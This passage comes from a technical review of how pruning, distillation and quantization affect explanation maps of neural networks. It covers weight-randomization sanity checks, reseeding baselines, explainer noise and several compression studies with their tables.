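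Some of the evidence is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the conjecture. When Park and colleagues added a penalty for changes in the map, the maps of compressed networks of the same size regained much of their lost overlap with the objects. Limited capacity therefore cannot have forced the maps to be distorted, although a network might in principle learn to produce a better map while still using a shortcut. *Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a small network for telling a handwritten 4 from a 9 kept a very similar map after losing 95% of its weights, but the task is simple and the maps were compared by eye. *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) reports that some maps became sharper with up to 30% pruning and noisier beyond that, so any harmful effect may appear only when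 compression is severe.

Researchers cannot tell from maps alone whether a network is using a shortcut or a different but sensible cue, so a proper test would have to change the pictures. They could cut the cats out of a set of photographs, paste them onto unrelated backgrounds and measure how much accuracy the original and compressed networks lose. If compression makes a network use the background as a shortcut, the compressed network should lose more accuracy than the original, and the difference should grow as the compressed network gets smaller.

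Planting a shortcut in the training data would give a clearer result. For example, the training pictures could include a small coloured square that matches the correct label 90% of the time. The researchers could then test each network on pictures where the square and the object indicate different labels, and count how often it predicts the square's label. They would also need to test a full-size network that had received the same additional training. If it predicted the square's label as often as the compressed network did, the cause would be the retraining rather than the reduced capacity.

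## Experiments that change the weights without compressing the network

A similarity score between the explanation maps of an original and a compressed network is hard to interpret without baselines. If the maps of two full-size networks, trained the same way with different random seeds, correlate at no more than 0.6, then a correlation of 0.6 after compression is not a large drop. Experiments that keep the network's size fixed can provide these baselines. Replacing the weights with random numbers shows how much of a map survives when the network has lost everything it learned. Retraining with a different seed shows how much maps differ between equally accurate networks, and rerunning the explainer on the same network shows how much they differ when the network has not changed.

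### Randomizing the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested common explainers on networks that classify photographs, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They replaced the weights with random values one layer at a time, starting at the output layer, until no learned weights remained. After each step, they explained the same image again and compared the new map with the original. They also randomized single layers while keeping the others intact.

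Input gradients and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. Guided Backprop, a version of the gradient that discards negative signals, produced maps that hardly changed even when every weight was random. Maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backprop by Grad-CAM, also hardly changed.

An explainer fails this test if its map stays the same, because the map then reveals nothing about what the network learned in training. Adebayo and colleagues compare such explainers to an edge detector, which traces outlines without using any network. Its output can look convincing because outlines often coincide with the object a person expects the network to use.

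In another experiment, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorized more than 95% of the training labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backprop still gave positive scores to most of the digit in a handwritten zero, as if the digit's shape had led to the network's answer.

High similarity between explanation maps before and after compression is informative only if the same explanation method gives low similarity after the weights are randomized. For example, someone could prune 90% of a network's weights and find that its Guided Backprop maps are almost identical to the originals, but the maps might have been just as similar if the weights had been replaced with random numbers.

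The outline of a bird remained visible in gradient times input and integrated gradients maps after several rounds of randomization. The rank correlation with the original map stayed well above zero when Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs of the scores, but when they kept the signs, it fell to zero almost as soon as they had randomized the top layers.

The outline persists because both methods multiply by the input. Suppose that a fifth of an image's pixels are white (value 1), the rest are black (value 0), and two networks' gradients are independent, normally distributed noise. Every black pixel scores zero in both maps, so both maps show the shape of the white area. The Pearson correlation between the maps is about 0 if signs are kept, but about 0.58 if absolute values are used, even though the gradients are unrelated.

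Even a plain gradient can trace the outlines of objects in an image. Adebayo and colleagues analyse a network with one 3 by 3 filter, followed by a ReLU and a sum over all positions. Each pixel affects nine neighbouring positions, each through a different filter weight, and the gradient at that pixel is the sum of the weights for the positions where the ReLU is on. In a uniform area, the ReLU is either on everywhere or off everywhere, so the gradient is constant. Near an edge, the ReLU is on at some positions and off at others, so the gradient varies and the edge shows up, whatever the filter's weights are.

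### Objections to the randomization test

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found that the randomization test conflicts with measures of faithfulness. Using three image classifiers and 1,000 photographs, they blurred the patches each explanation method scored highest and measured how far the classifier's confidence fell. Guided Backprop and several forms of layer-wise relevance propagation clearly outperformed gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients on this measure, although they had scored worse than those methods in the randomization test.

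One cause of the conflict is that the randomization test rewards noise. If a map is random noise, its covariance with any other map is about zero, and the second factor in the SSIM formula shrinks to

$$\frac{C_2}{\sigma^2+\sigma'^2+C_2}$$

which is close to zero. Binder and colleagues prove that, as long as the covariance is not negative, no map can be expected to do better. An explainer that drew a new random picture each time would therefore get an excellent score while containing no information. The gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which helps them in this test.

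The other cause is that randomizing the top layers leaves part of the network's behaviour intact. The network is $f(x)=g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the lower layers and $g$ is the top layers. If $\phi$ does not respond to the surface of a lake, the output cannot depend on that surface whatever $g$ is, so an accurate map must give it a score of zero both before and after $g$ is randomized.

Strong activations in the lower layers also tend to stay important. Binder and colleagues compare two groups of neurons, one with activations at least $K$ times as large as the other's, and give both groups random weights. For groups of equal size and $K=10$, if the strong group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the weak group contributes more is at most about 3%.

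Skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer unchanged, have a similar effect. When Binder and colleagues randomized a layer near the top of ResNet-34, an image classifier with such connections, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original scores. The relevance map also barely changed, which is the right result when the output has largely stayed the same.

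They conclude that the test can show whether an explainer responds to the weights at all, but should not be used to rank explainers that do. They also point out that a randomized network is unlike any that people would deploy. Compression changes a network much less than randomization does, so an explainer could pass the test and still be too coarse to reflect the effect of removing 20% of the weights.

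The outcome also depends on the images. If an image contains one object, the maps of a trained and a random network may both follow its outline. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Yona and Greenfeld made images with more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. The maps highlighted whichever object determined the label and looked different from the maps of a random network. Guided Backprop and the plain gradient both passed this version of the test.

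Hedström, Weber and colleagues proposed two changes to the weight-randomization test in *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2024). One averages each map over several noisy copies of the input before comparing maps, which reduces the advantage that noisy explainers have. The other randomizes all the weights and measures how much the entropy of the map's scores rises, as a measure of complexity, instead of measuring similarity between maps. An edge detector would show no rise, and an explainer that produced pure noise would show almost none, because its maps would be complex from the start.

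### Small random changes to the weights

Random changes to the weights can also be part of an explainer. NoiseGrad, which Bykov, Hedström and colleagues introduced in 2021, multiplies the weights by random numbers with an average of 1 and computes a map for the altered network. It repeats this many times and averages the maps.

Averaging gradients over random weight changes smooths out kinks. In the earlier example of a weight rounded from 8 to 7.8, the gradients before and after rounding had a cosine similarity of only 0.12. If the explainer averages over random changes to that weight with a standard deviation of 5%, rounding changes the map from about $(1,5.4)$ to $(1,3.7)$, and the similarity is 0.997. But the averaged map describes a group of similar networks rather than the exact network in use. In the example with duplicate features, the noise cancels out and the averaged map is the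 same as the plain gradient.

Tan (2025), in *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations*, uses sensitivity to the weights as a criterion for judging explainers. Under this criterion, features and parameters should have a strong effect on the explanation when they have a strong effect on the prediction, and a weak effect when their effect on the prediction is weak.

Explainers can differ on this criterion in the linear model $f=\theta\cdot x$. Changing the weight $\theta_i$ changes both the score and the gradient-times-input attribution at a rate of $x_i$, but it changes the plain gradient at a rate of 1 whatever the input. Changing the weight on a black pixel ($x_i=0$) therefore changes the gradient map without changing the prediction.

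The criterion works less well when several weights change at once. If two features are duplicates, shifting weight from one to the other should change a faithful map, even though every prediction on the data stays the same.

### Reseeding image classifiers

In *Agree to Disagree*, Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021) trained the same architectures repeatedly, changing only the random seed, the order of the training data or the dropout rate (the share of neurons switched off at random during training). They used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 77,483 chest X-rays labelled for edema, a build-up of fluid. They explained the networks' predictions with SHAP and integrated gradients.

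For each pair of networks, they trained a logistic regression classifier to tell which network a map came from. If its accuracy is $M$, the separability of the two sets of maps is

$$S=2\,|M-0.5|$$

and consistency is 1 minus the average separability over all pairs. A classifier that can only guess gives a consistency of 1, and a classifier that is always right gives 0.

| Model | Data | Explainer | Accuracy on the task | Consistency of maps |
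|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | Digits | SHAP | 94% | 0.94 |
| Fully connected network | Digits | SHAP | 98% | 0.07 |
| Convolutional network | Digits | SHAP | 99% | 0.07 |
| Convolutional network | Digits | Integrated gradients | 99% | 0 |
| ResNet18 | Digits | SHAP | 99% | 0 |
| Ensemble of 10 ResNets | Digits | SHAP | 99% | 0.22 |
| DenseNet-121 | X-rays | SHAP | 76% | 0.33 |
| DenseNet-121 | X-rays | Integrated gradients | 76% | 0.17 |

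Watson and colleagues summarize these results as a consistency of about 33% for deep networks and 94% for support vector machines. But they measured the 33% on X-rays and the 94% on digits. On digits, the single deep networks scored between 0 and 7%.

A classifier can detect tiny differences if they are systematic, so the maps may have looked similar despite these low figures. Suppose that each of the 784 pixel scores in a digit's map varies from image to image with a standard deviation of 1, independently of the others, and that retraining adds 0.1 to half the scores and subtracts 0.1 from the rest, in the same pattern for every image. The two maps of any one image then have a correlation of about 0.995. By combining all the shifts, a classifier could still tell which network produced a map 92% of the time, which gives a consistency of 0.16.

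The measure can also miss large differences. If two networks gave unrelated maps for each image but the two sets of maps had the same overall statistics, the classifier could only guess, and the consistency would be 1.

The 94% for the support vector machine is not very surprising. Training one means solving a convex problem, which normally has a single best solution, so a new seed should produce almost the same model. The result mainly confirms that nearly identical models receive nearly identical maps.

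For the deep networks, SHAP's sampling is unlikely to be the main cause of the differences, because integrated gradients doesn't sample and was even less consistent. Watson and colleagues also compared the layers of convolutional networks trained with different seeds. The final layers were very similar but the convolutional layers were not, which is consistent with the networks giving similar answers but different maps. The researchers suspect that the networks picked up different accidental patterns in the data. Some of the differences between X-ray maps did fall on the background, but others fell on the heart and lungs, where two networks might both be using sensible evidence.

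### Reseeding on tabular data

Black and colleagues, who proved that classifiers assigning identical labels can have unrelated gradients, also measured how much gradients differ between ordinary networks. For each of five tabular data sets, they trained 500 networks with different seeds and another 500 that differed only in which single training example was left out. They drew 24 networks from each group and compared the input gradients of all 276 pairs within the group on the same test cases.

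As a baseline, they also compared one network's maps of different cases. The table shows what share of the five most important features two maps had in common, on average.

| Data set | Same network, different cases | Same case, new seed | Same case, one training example removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 20% | 27% | 49% |
| Seizure | 14% | 12% | 25% |
| Warfarin dosing | 37% | 67% | 92% |
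| Taiwanese Credit | 55% | 76% | 91% |
| Adult (income) | 46% | 83% | 89% |

On German Credit, two networks' explanations of the same customer were barely more alike than one network's explanations of two different customers. This data set has only 800 training examples, and the networks also disagreed about many predictions. On the income data, two networks shared more than four of their top five features on average. The average SSIM between explanations from different seeds was 0.82 for microscope images of colon tissue but only 0.25 for small pictures of clothing.

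Compression studies therefore can't all use the same figure for baseline variation. If a pruned German Credit network shared half of its top five features with the original, it would be closer to the original than a typical retrained copy. On the income data, the same overlap would suggest that pruning had changed the explanation far more than retraining typically does.

Combining several networks makes the maps more stable. Suppose that each map is the sum of a pattern common to all the networks and an independent part that depends on the seed. If two single maps have a correlation of $r$, the averages of two separate groups of $n$ maps have a correlation of

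$$\frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r}$$

With $r=0.28$, the figure for German Credit, and $n=10$, this gives 0.80. Real networks may not fit this simple model, but Black and colleagues found that ensembles roughly doubled the agreement between maps on average.

They also propose selective ensembles, which decline to answer when the networks' vote is too close. With the usual 5% threshold, an ensemble of five never answers, because even a unanimous vote has a probability of 6.25% if each network votes at random. With ten networks, no two ensembles gave conflicting answers on any test case. These ensembles declined to answer in 29% of cases on German Credit and 3% to 6% on the other data sets. However, running ten networks instead of one defeats the purpose of compression, and the averaged map explains the ensemble rather than any single network in it.

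*Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (Bensmail, 2026) examines what an average can hide. The models were logistic regressions trained to tell tumours from normal tissue using the activity of 1,000 genes, with a penalty on large weights similar to weight decay. Each model has a single best solution, so changing the random seed makes no difference. Bensmail instead varied the strength of the penalty, using 100 strengths on each of 100 splits of the data.

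Strongly and weakly penalized models differed in accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points, but their top-ranked genes differed. HMGCS2 was among the top 50 genes for strongly penalized models in 73 of the 100 divisions, and for weakly penalized models in none.

Bensmail then simulated researchers who try a range of penalty strengths, average the explanations and report the top 50 genes. The reported list shared an average of 41 genes with the closest single model, but the researcher's choice of where to centre the range mostly determined which model was closest. The averages also tended to combine genes from strongly and weakly penalized models more fully than any single model did. A control that varies only the random seed can therefore understate how much explanations vary among equally accurate models. If a compressed network was trained with a different weight decay from the original,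 some of the change in its explanation map may come from that difference.

### Reseeding language models

In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2023), Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues fine-tuned CamemBERT, a French language model with 110 million parameters, to distinguish news reports from opinion articles. They did this 200 times with different seeds and selected the 100 networks with the closest accuracies, all between 95.0% and 95.7%. They then used layer-wise relevance propagation to score every word in two short texts that all the networks had classified the same way.

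The correlation between the maps of different networks was 0.13 for one text and 0.38 for the other. Two texts are too few to establish a typical value, but the differences can matter to a reader. For one passage about a parliamentary motion, two networks' maps emphasized punctuation and conjunctions, while a third network's map emphasized nouns such as "parties" and "government". A logistic regression on 19 linguistic features gave the same explanation every time, but its accuracy was only 88.9%.

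Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, studied what this variation depends on. They fine-tuned 200 models per data set, using CamemBERT for French and RoBERTa for English, and kept only networks whose accuracies did not differ significantly. They explained texts on which all these networks agreed. Their version of relevance propagation is deterministic, so any difference between the maps came from training.

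They measured stability by correlating each network's map with the average map of the others. This gives higher values than comparing networks in pairs. If every pair of maps has a correlation of $r$, the correlation with the average of many maps is about $\sqrt{r}$, so a stability of 0.7 corresponds to a pairwise correlation of about 0.5.

In the simplest task, every sentence had ten words and contained either "John" or "James". The networks classified every sentence correctly, and their maps were almost identical, with nearly all the relevance on the name. Shuffling the words lowered stability slightly. When Loncour and colleagues replaced "James" with a random word, the networks had to recognize one class by the absence of "John". Stability in that class fell to about 0.7. Relevance propagation can only score words that are present, so it had no clear evidence to highlight.

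Map stability differed most between two realistic tasks. Maps were more stable for networks that sorted abstracts into astrophysics and mathematics (99.8% accuracy) than for networks that sorted French articles into news and opinion (about 96%). Loncour and colleagues suggest that scientific abstracts contain more words that indicate the category. But the two datasets also differed in language and length, so the experiment does not isolate the cause.

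### The explainer's own randomness and settings

Some of the difference between two maps may come from the explainer. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, varied the seeds and settings of several explainers while keeping the networks fixed. They used two standard image classifiers, adversarially trained versions of both, and 1,735 photographs. LIME's maps changed with the seed alone, but changing its number of superpixels made the average insertion score vary 130 times as much as changing the seed did.

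They also tested an explainer that slides a blank square across the picture and records how much the network's confidence falls. For a tennis ball 84 pixels wide, squares of up to 29 pixels gave an empty map, because covering a small part of the ball hardly affected the prediction. Changing the square's size by one pixel barely changed the maps, but the localization error on a given image still varied by about 10% of its average. Averaging the scores over the whole data set hid much of this variation.

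An explainer's settings can also make different networks' explanations look alike. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image. As Bansal and colleagues increased the number of copies, an ordinary network's SmoothGrad map became more like the plain gradient map of an adversarially trained network, and the SSIM between the two maps rose by a factor of up to about 1.4. Smoothing could similarly hide the effect of compression.

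SHAP usually fills in missing features from a random sample of background data. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran it on the same networks with five different samples of 100 records. On a data set of 45,000 borrowers, two runs on the same transformer network ranked different features first 43% of the time. The Euclidean distance between the two runs' scores almost never exceeded the paper's reference level for random variation. When several features have similar scores, small changes can reorder them.

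Hwang and colleagues also compared the effect of the background sample with that of the training seed. They varied the seed with the explainer's settings fixed, then varied the background sample with the network fixed. On data sets with fewer than 1,000 records, retraining generally changed the explanations more than changing the background sample did, while the reverse was true on those with about 45,000. The experiment does not completely separate the two effects because SHAP also samples subsets of features, which they could not fully control.

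Larger background samples make SHAP scores more stable. In *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022), Yuan, Liu and colleagues used SHAP to explain a network's predictions from hospital records. Increasing the sample from 100 to 1,000 patients cut the variance of the scores roughly tenfold for most variables, and from 153 to 11 for age. Replacing the sample with a few representative records chosen by K-means clustering also makes SHAP more stable, but it changes the quantity that SHAP estimates. On the data set of borrowers, Hwang and colleagues found that 78% to 90% of the explanations based on K-means had a top three that differed from the full-data result by more than their reference level.

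Repeated runs make it possible to subtract the explainer's noise. Let $a$ and $a'$ be maps from two independent runs on the original network, and let $b$ and $b'$ be maps from two runs on the compressed network. If $\mu_a$ and $\mu_b$ are the average maps over many runs, then

$$\lVert\mu_a-\mu_b\rVert^2=\mathbb{E}\lVert a-b\rVert^2-\tfrac12\mathbb{E}\lVert a-a'\rVert^2-\tfrac12\mathbb{E}\lVert b-b'\rVert^2$$

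Suppose the average squared distance is 0.05 between the two networks' explanations, 0.04 between explainer runs on the original network and 0.03 between runs on the compressed network. The change due to the network is $0.05-0.02-0.015=0.015$, and the other 70% of the observed distance is noise from the explainer. If the explainer is SHAP, the background samples for both networks must come from the same data. The correction is unnecessary if the explainer is deterministic.

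The same calculation can separate the effect of pruning from random variation in the fine-tuning that follows it. In this case, $a$ and $a'$ are maps of two full-size copies of the original network, fine-tuned with different seeds, and $b$ and $b'$ are maps of two pruned copies that received the same fine-tuning. With a deterministic explainer, the result is the change due to pruning. A study of post-training quantization normally needs to correct only for randomness in the explainer.

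## Experiments that compare maps before and after compression

By their own account, Park and colleagues were the first to show that compressing a network distorts its attribution maps. They used the VGG16 image classifier and Pascal VOC 2012, a collection of photographs that can each contain several kinds of object. The network started from weights trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection. After training it further on Pascal VOC, they compressed it in three ways:

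- They distilled it into students with a half, a quarter or an eighth as many channels in every layer.
- They removed 70% of its channels in a single step (structured pruning) and fine-tuned the rest.
- They removed the smallest weights over 16 rounds (unstructured pruning), with fine-tuning after each round.

One experiment compared each network's Grad-CAM maps with hand-drawn outlines of the objects in 1,449 photographs. For each network, it counted only correct predictions.

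| Network | Weights | Accuracy (mAP) | Localization AUC | Point accuracy | Cosine similarity to original maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original VGG16 | 15.2 million | 91.8 | 88.8 | 80.2 | – |
| Unstructured pruning | 0.53 million | 87.4 | 84.1 | 75.4 | 0.79 |
| Structured pruning | 3.27 million | 83.8 | 80.0 | 75.3 | – |
| Student, half the channels | about 4 million | 83.8 | 82.5 | 72.0 | 0.71 |
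| Student, a quarter | about 1 million | 81.3 | 80.6 | 68.9 | 0.65 |
| Student, an eighth | 0.29 million | 76.9 | 78.7 | 67.3 | 0.56 |

Mean average precision (mAP) measures how well a network's scores rank pictures that contain an object above pictures that don't, averaged over the classes. A perfect score is 100. The two sizes marked "about" are estimates from the number of channels.

Both localization measures fell in every compressed network. The peak of the map lay on the object for 80% of the original network's correct predictions, but only 67% of the smallest student's. Each percentage is based on a different set of pictures, the ones that network classified correctly. A weaker network probably classifies mostly the easier pictures correctly, so the table may understate the fall.

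The cosine similarities are harder to judge. Grad-CAM sets negative scores to zero, so even two unrelated maps have a positive cosine similarity, about 0.32 if the scores are normally distributed around zero beforehand. Even the smallest student's maps were more similar to the original's than that. But the chance level may be higher for photographs, and Park and colleagues did not measure how much a full-size network's maps change when it is retrained with a different random seed.

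The researchers repeated the test with layer-wise relevance propagation and two related methods, excitation backpropagation and relative attributing propagation, to check whether the fall in localization was specific to Grad-CAM. The table shows how many points of localization AUC each explainer lost.

| Compression | Grad-CAM | Excitation backpropagation | Layer-wise relevance propagation | Relative attributing propagation |
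|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest student | 10.1 | 7.8 | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| Structured pruning | 8.8 | 5.1 | 3.7 | 5.2 |
| Unstructured pruning | 4.1 or 4.7 | 2.2 | 3.7 | 3.4 |

The paper gives two values for Grad-CAM after unstructured pruning. Localization and point accuracy both fell in all 12 cases, so the effect does not depend on Grad-CAM alone. However, all four explainers send a signal backwards through the network's layers, so the check does not cover methods such as LIME, which rely only on the network's outputs.

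Park and colleagues also removed each map's highest-scoring pixels from the training pictures and trained a new classifier on the altered pictures. It did worse than a classifier trained on pictures with random pixels removed, whether the maps came from the original network or from the student with a quarter of the channels. The student's maps therefore gave high scores to pixels that carry information about the label. This does not establish that the student relied on those pixels, because the test measures how well a different classifier performs.

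### Whether performance was preserved

Performance did not match on Pascal VOC, although Park and colleagues write that compression can destroy a network's explainability "even with matched performance". The smallest student lost 15 points of mAP, and its F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, fell from 78.4 to 52.5. The network with unstructured pruning kept the most accuracy, but its F1 score still fell to 70.2. Counting only correct predictions removes the errors, but the outputs can still differ because a network can give the right label with much less confidence than before.

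The distillation result also mixes compression with retraining. The original network was pretrained on ImageNet, while the students started from random weights and learned only from 5,717 Pascal VOC images and the teacher's outputs. Their maps may have changed because the students lacked this pretraining rather than because they were small.

The measurements give some support to this explanation. The student with half the channels had about seven times as many weights as the network with unstructured pruning, whose weights came from the original. Yet the student's maps were less like the original's (0.71 against 0.79), and its localization was worse. The experiment did not include a full-size VGG16 trained from random weights on Pascal VOC, which would have shown how much the missing ImageNet training matters.

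The pruning comparison has a milder version of the same problem. The pruned network received 480 more passes through the training data over 16 rounds, while the original had received 250 in total. Its weight decay was also a fifth as strong, and Bensmail's gene experiments suggest that this difference alone can alter explanations. Giving an unpruned copy the same extra training would separate these effects from the effect of removing weights.

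Park and colleagues come closer to a comparison at equal accuracy in their appendix on ImageNet, where they pruned VGG16 in one step and fine-tuned it for 10 passes.

| Weights removed | Accuracy | Localization AUC | Point accuracy | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.4% | 81.6 | 91.9 | – |
| 60% | 73.3% | 76.0 | 91.2 | 0.975 |
| 90% | 70.4% | 75.4 | 90.4 | 0.925 |

Removing 60% of the weights lowered accuracy by only 0.06 percentage points, and the maps stayed very similar to the originals, as measured by cosine similarity. The peak of the map fell on the object almost as often as before. In a separate test, removing 10% of ResNet34's channels produced maps with a cosine similarity of 0.982 to the originals.

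AUC can fall by 5.6 points while cosine similarity is 0.975 because the two measures respond to different parts of the map. The highest scores dominate the cosine, while AUC depends on the order of all the pixels. Suppose an object covers 50 of 100 pixels. Ten of its pixels score 1, the other 40 score 0.1, and the background scores 0, so the AUC is 1. If the 40 weak object pixels fall to 0 and the background rises to 0.05, the AUC falls to 0.2, but the cosine similarity between the two maps is still 0.974. Much of the fall on ImageNet could therefore come from faint parts of the map that a viewer would hardly notice.

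Park and colleagues suspect that the maps changed less on ImageNet because most of its pictures show a single object in the centre. The smaller loss of accuracy could also explain this. Their labels for the outlined pictures did not match the network's classes, so these scores also include wrong predictions.

### Pruning with and without fine-tuning

Pruning a network without fine-tuning it isolates the effect of the removal. Tan (2024), in *Evaluating Explanation Robustness to Model Pruning*, removed only the least important neurons. Prediction performance did not noticeably change, but the explanations became badly corrupted. According to Tan, most popular explainers are not robust even to the simplest pruning algorithms.

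In *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026) found a closer link between maps and accuracy. They trained two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, on chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. They then removed 5% to 95% of the weights by four methods and measured how much the top 20% of pixels in the Grad-CAM maps overlapped.

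Two of the methods involved no retraining. When Khalid and colleagues removed the smallest weights, the maps stayed almost identical at low levels of pruning but changed abruptly at high levels. Accuracy followed the same pattern. When they removed weights at random, both the maps and accuracy deteriorated quickly. Anyone monitoring accuracy would therefore have had warning of the large changes in the maps.

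Khalid and colleagues' result may differ from Tan's because they used only Grad-CAM, whose coarse grid hides small changes, while Tan tested a range of methods. Tan also removed whole neurons, which Khalid and colleagues did not.

The other two methods chose which weights to remove before training on the medical images. SNIP removes the weights that matter least to the training loss, and GraSP is designed to keep the weights that help the network keep learning. SNIP kept maps closest to the original network's at extreme levels of pruning. With GraSP, the maps diverged immediately and then changed little.

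These networks were trained separately from the original, so some of the difference in their maps comes from training. A SNIP network with only 5% of its weights removed is almost a retrained copy of the original. The overlap at 5% therefore gives a rough measure of baseline variation for judging the overlap at 95%.

Khalid and colleagues also masked the highest-scoring regions step by step and measured how far each network's confidence fell. The faithfulness scores of SNIP and GraSP networks stayed fairly level across the whole range, even as their maps became less similar to the original network's. The changed maps therefore still marked regions that affected the pruned network's output. Accuracy fell most for rare diseases, but neither the similarity nor the faithfulness of the maps varied with how common the disease was.

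To find out why maps broke down after heavy pruning, Khalid and colleagues examined the feature maps that Grad-CAM combines and the gradients it uses to weight them. In ResNet-50 on X-rays, removing the smallest 95% of weights without retraining left only 3% of activations near zero, compared with 58% in the original network. But virtually all the gradients were below 0.0001, compared with 29% before pruning. The last layer still responded to the image, but changes in its activations had little effect on the class score.

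They describe this collapse of the gradients as a plausible cause of the broken maps. But they rescaled every map to run from 0 to 1, so small gradients cannot be the whole explanation. Dividing all the gradients by 1,000 would leave such a map unchanged, so their relative sizes must have changed too. GraSP also pushed 76% to 93% of gradients below the threshold without a similar loss of faithfulness. A blank or shapeless map may also be accurate if the ruined network's output barely depends on the picture.

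Ghosh and Batmanghelich (2023), in *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis with Explainability Methods*, pruned networks in rounds. In each round they removed 10% of the remaining weights, reset the others to their starting values and retrained them, stopping when 23% of the weights were left. They compared the Grad-CAM maps by eye. For pictures of birds, the original network's maps highlighted the body, while the smallest network's maps also highlighted the background.

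By then the bird network had about 28% of its weights left, and its accuracy had fallen from 84.8% to 48%. Ghosh and Batmanghelich suggest that attention to the wrong pixels may explain the fall, but damage to the network could equally have caused both the misplaced attention and the lower accuracy. Compressed networks that people would want to use normally keep most of their accuracy, so the experiment is weak evidence about them.

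The researchers also fitted a simple model that predicts the species from concepts such as "grey breast", using each network's internal representation. For the house sparrow, a grey breast remained among the three most important concepts after compression, but a notched tail and a cone-shaped bill replaced black upper parts and brown as the main colour. A cone-shaped bill is a sensible way to recognise a sparrow, so such a change isn't necessarily for the worse. For malignant skin lesions, though, the most important concepts after compression included a pattern that the researchers consider clinically irrelevant.

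### Distilled networks as accurate as their teacher

Wilfling, Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich (2024), in *Evaluating the Quality of Saliency Maps for Distilled Convolutional Neural Networks*, included small networks trained without a teacher, a control that Park and colleagues' distillation experiment lacked. The teacher was ResNet-50, and the small networks were MobileNetV3-small, which has about a tenth as many weights. The researchers trained five small networks on 50 ImageNet categories at each of five values of $\lambda$, the weight of the teacher's probabilities in the training objective, which ranged from 0 (true labels only) to 1 (teacher only). They scored the maps from Grad-CAM and three of its variants on faithfulness and localization.

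Compression did not reduce accuracy much, if at all. The teacher had an accuracy of 81.5%, and the small networks averaged between 80.5% and 84.4%, with the highest average at $\lambda=1$. But among the small networks, those trained without a teacher consistently had the best maps, and those trained with a mixture of the two losses had the worst localization. The teacher's maps were better than the distilled students' on both localization measures and one of the two faithfulness measures.

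The maps of the small networks trained without a teacher were not degraded, so small size alone does not explain the damage. This counts against Park and colleagues' conjecture that limited capacity forces a network to use shortcuts. It is consistent with the theory that matching a teacher's probabilities only loosely constrains the student's gradients.

Wilfling and colleagues used a temperature of 50, which turns the scores of 6, 3 and 0 for cat, dog and sofa in the earlier example into probabilities of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.31. Such flat probabilities give a weak training signal. The signal shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/T^2$, and the published objective has no factor to compensate. The true labels should therefore have dominated the mixed objectives, so it is not clear why networks trained on those objectives produced worse maps than networks trained on labels alone.

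The teacher may have scored low on the other faithfulness measure because it was trained differently from the students. Wilfling and colleagues blacked out random rectangles in the students' training pictures so that the images in the deletion tests would differ less from the training data, but they used a pretrained teacher that had not been trained this way. They studied only one pair of architectures and say that the results "hint at the possibility" of an effect.

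### Quantization of five image classifiers

Post-training quantization involves no retraining and keeps the architecture the same, so it allows a cleaner comparison. Rabbi and colleagues fine-tuned each of five networks on two binary classification tasks, then quantized them to INT8 and INT4. One task was telling pizza from steak (1,250 pictures), and the other was telling "bike" from "bicycle" in pictures of vehicles in Bangladesh (1,000 pictures).

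The quantization method rounds weights so that each layer's outputs stay close to the original outputs. It may therefore round a weight to a value other than the nearest one if that offsets other rounding errors. It rounds only the weights and leaves the activations in floating point, so Grad-CAM can use ordinary gradients. The table shows the average agreement with the original network's maps.

| Network | Grad-CAM correlation, INT8 | Grad-CAM correlation, INT4 | LIME correlation, INT8 | LIME correlation, INT4 | LIME top-20% overlap, INT8 | LIME top-20% overlap, INT4 |
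|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| VGG19 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| ResNet18 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

DenseNet161's maps barely changed. At INT4, its LIME maps shared about 88% of their top pixels with the original network's. EfficientNet-B0's LIME maps shared only 25% at INT8 and 23% at INT4, compared with 20% expected by chance. For LIME, the five networks ranked in the same order by the structural similarity index.

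Grad-CAM changed much less than LIME in the two most sensitive networks. At INT4, EfficientNet-B0's Grad-CAM maps still shared about 60% of their top pixels with the original network's maps. Grad-CAM's coarse grid probably smooths out some changes, while LIME's greyed-out pictures may expose differences that ordinary photographs do not.

Rabbi and colleagues attribute EfficientNet-B0's sensitivity to compound scaling, a rule for increasing a network's depth, width and input resolution together. But EfficientNet-B0 is the base model to which its designers applied that rule to make larger versions. A more likely cause is its use of depthwise convolutions, in which each filter handles a single channel. MobileNetV2, the other sensitive network, uses them too. The weights of different channels can then vary widely in size, and a rounding step that suits the large ones may be too coarse for the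 small ones. The experiment did not test either explanation.

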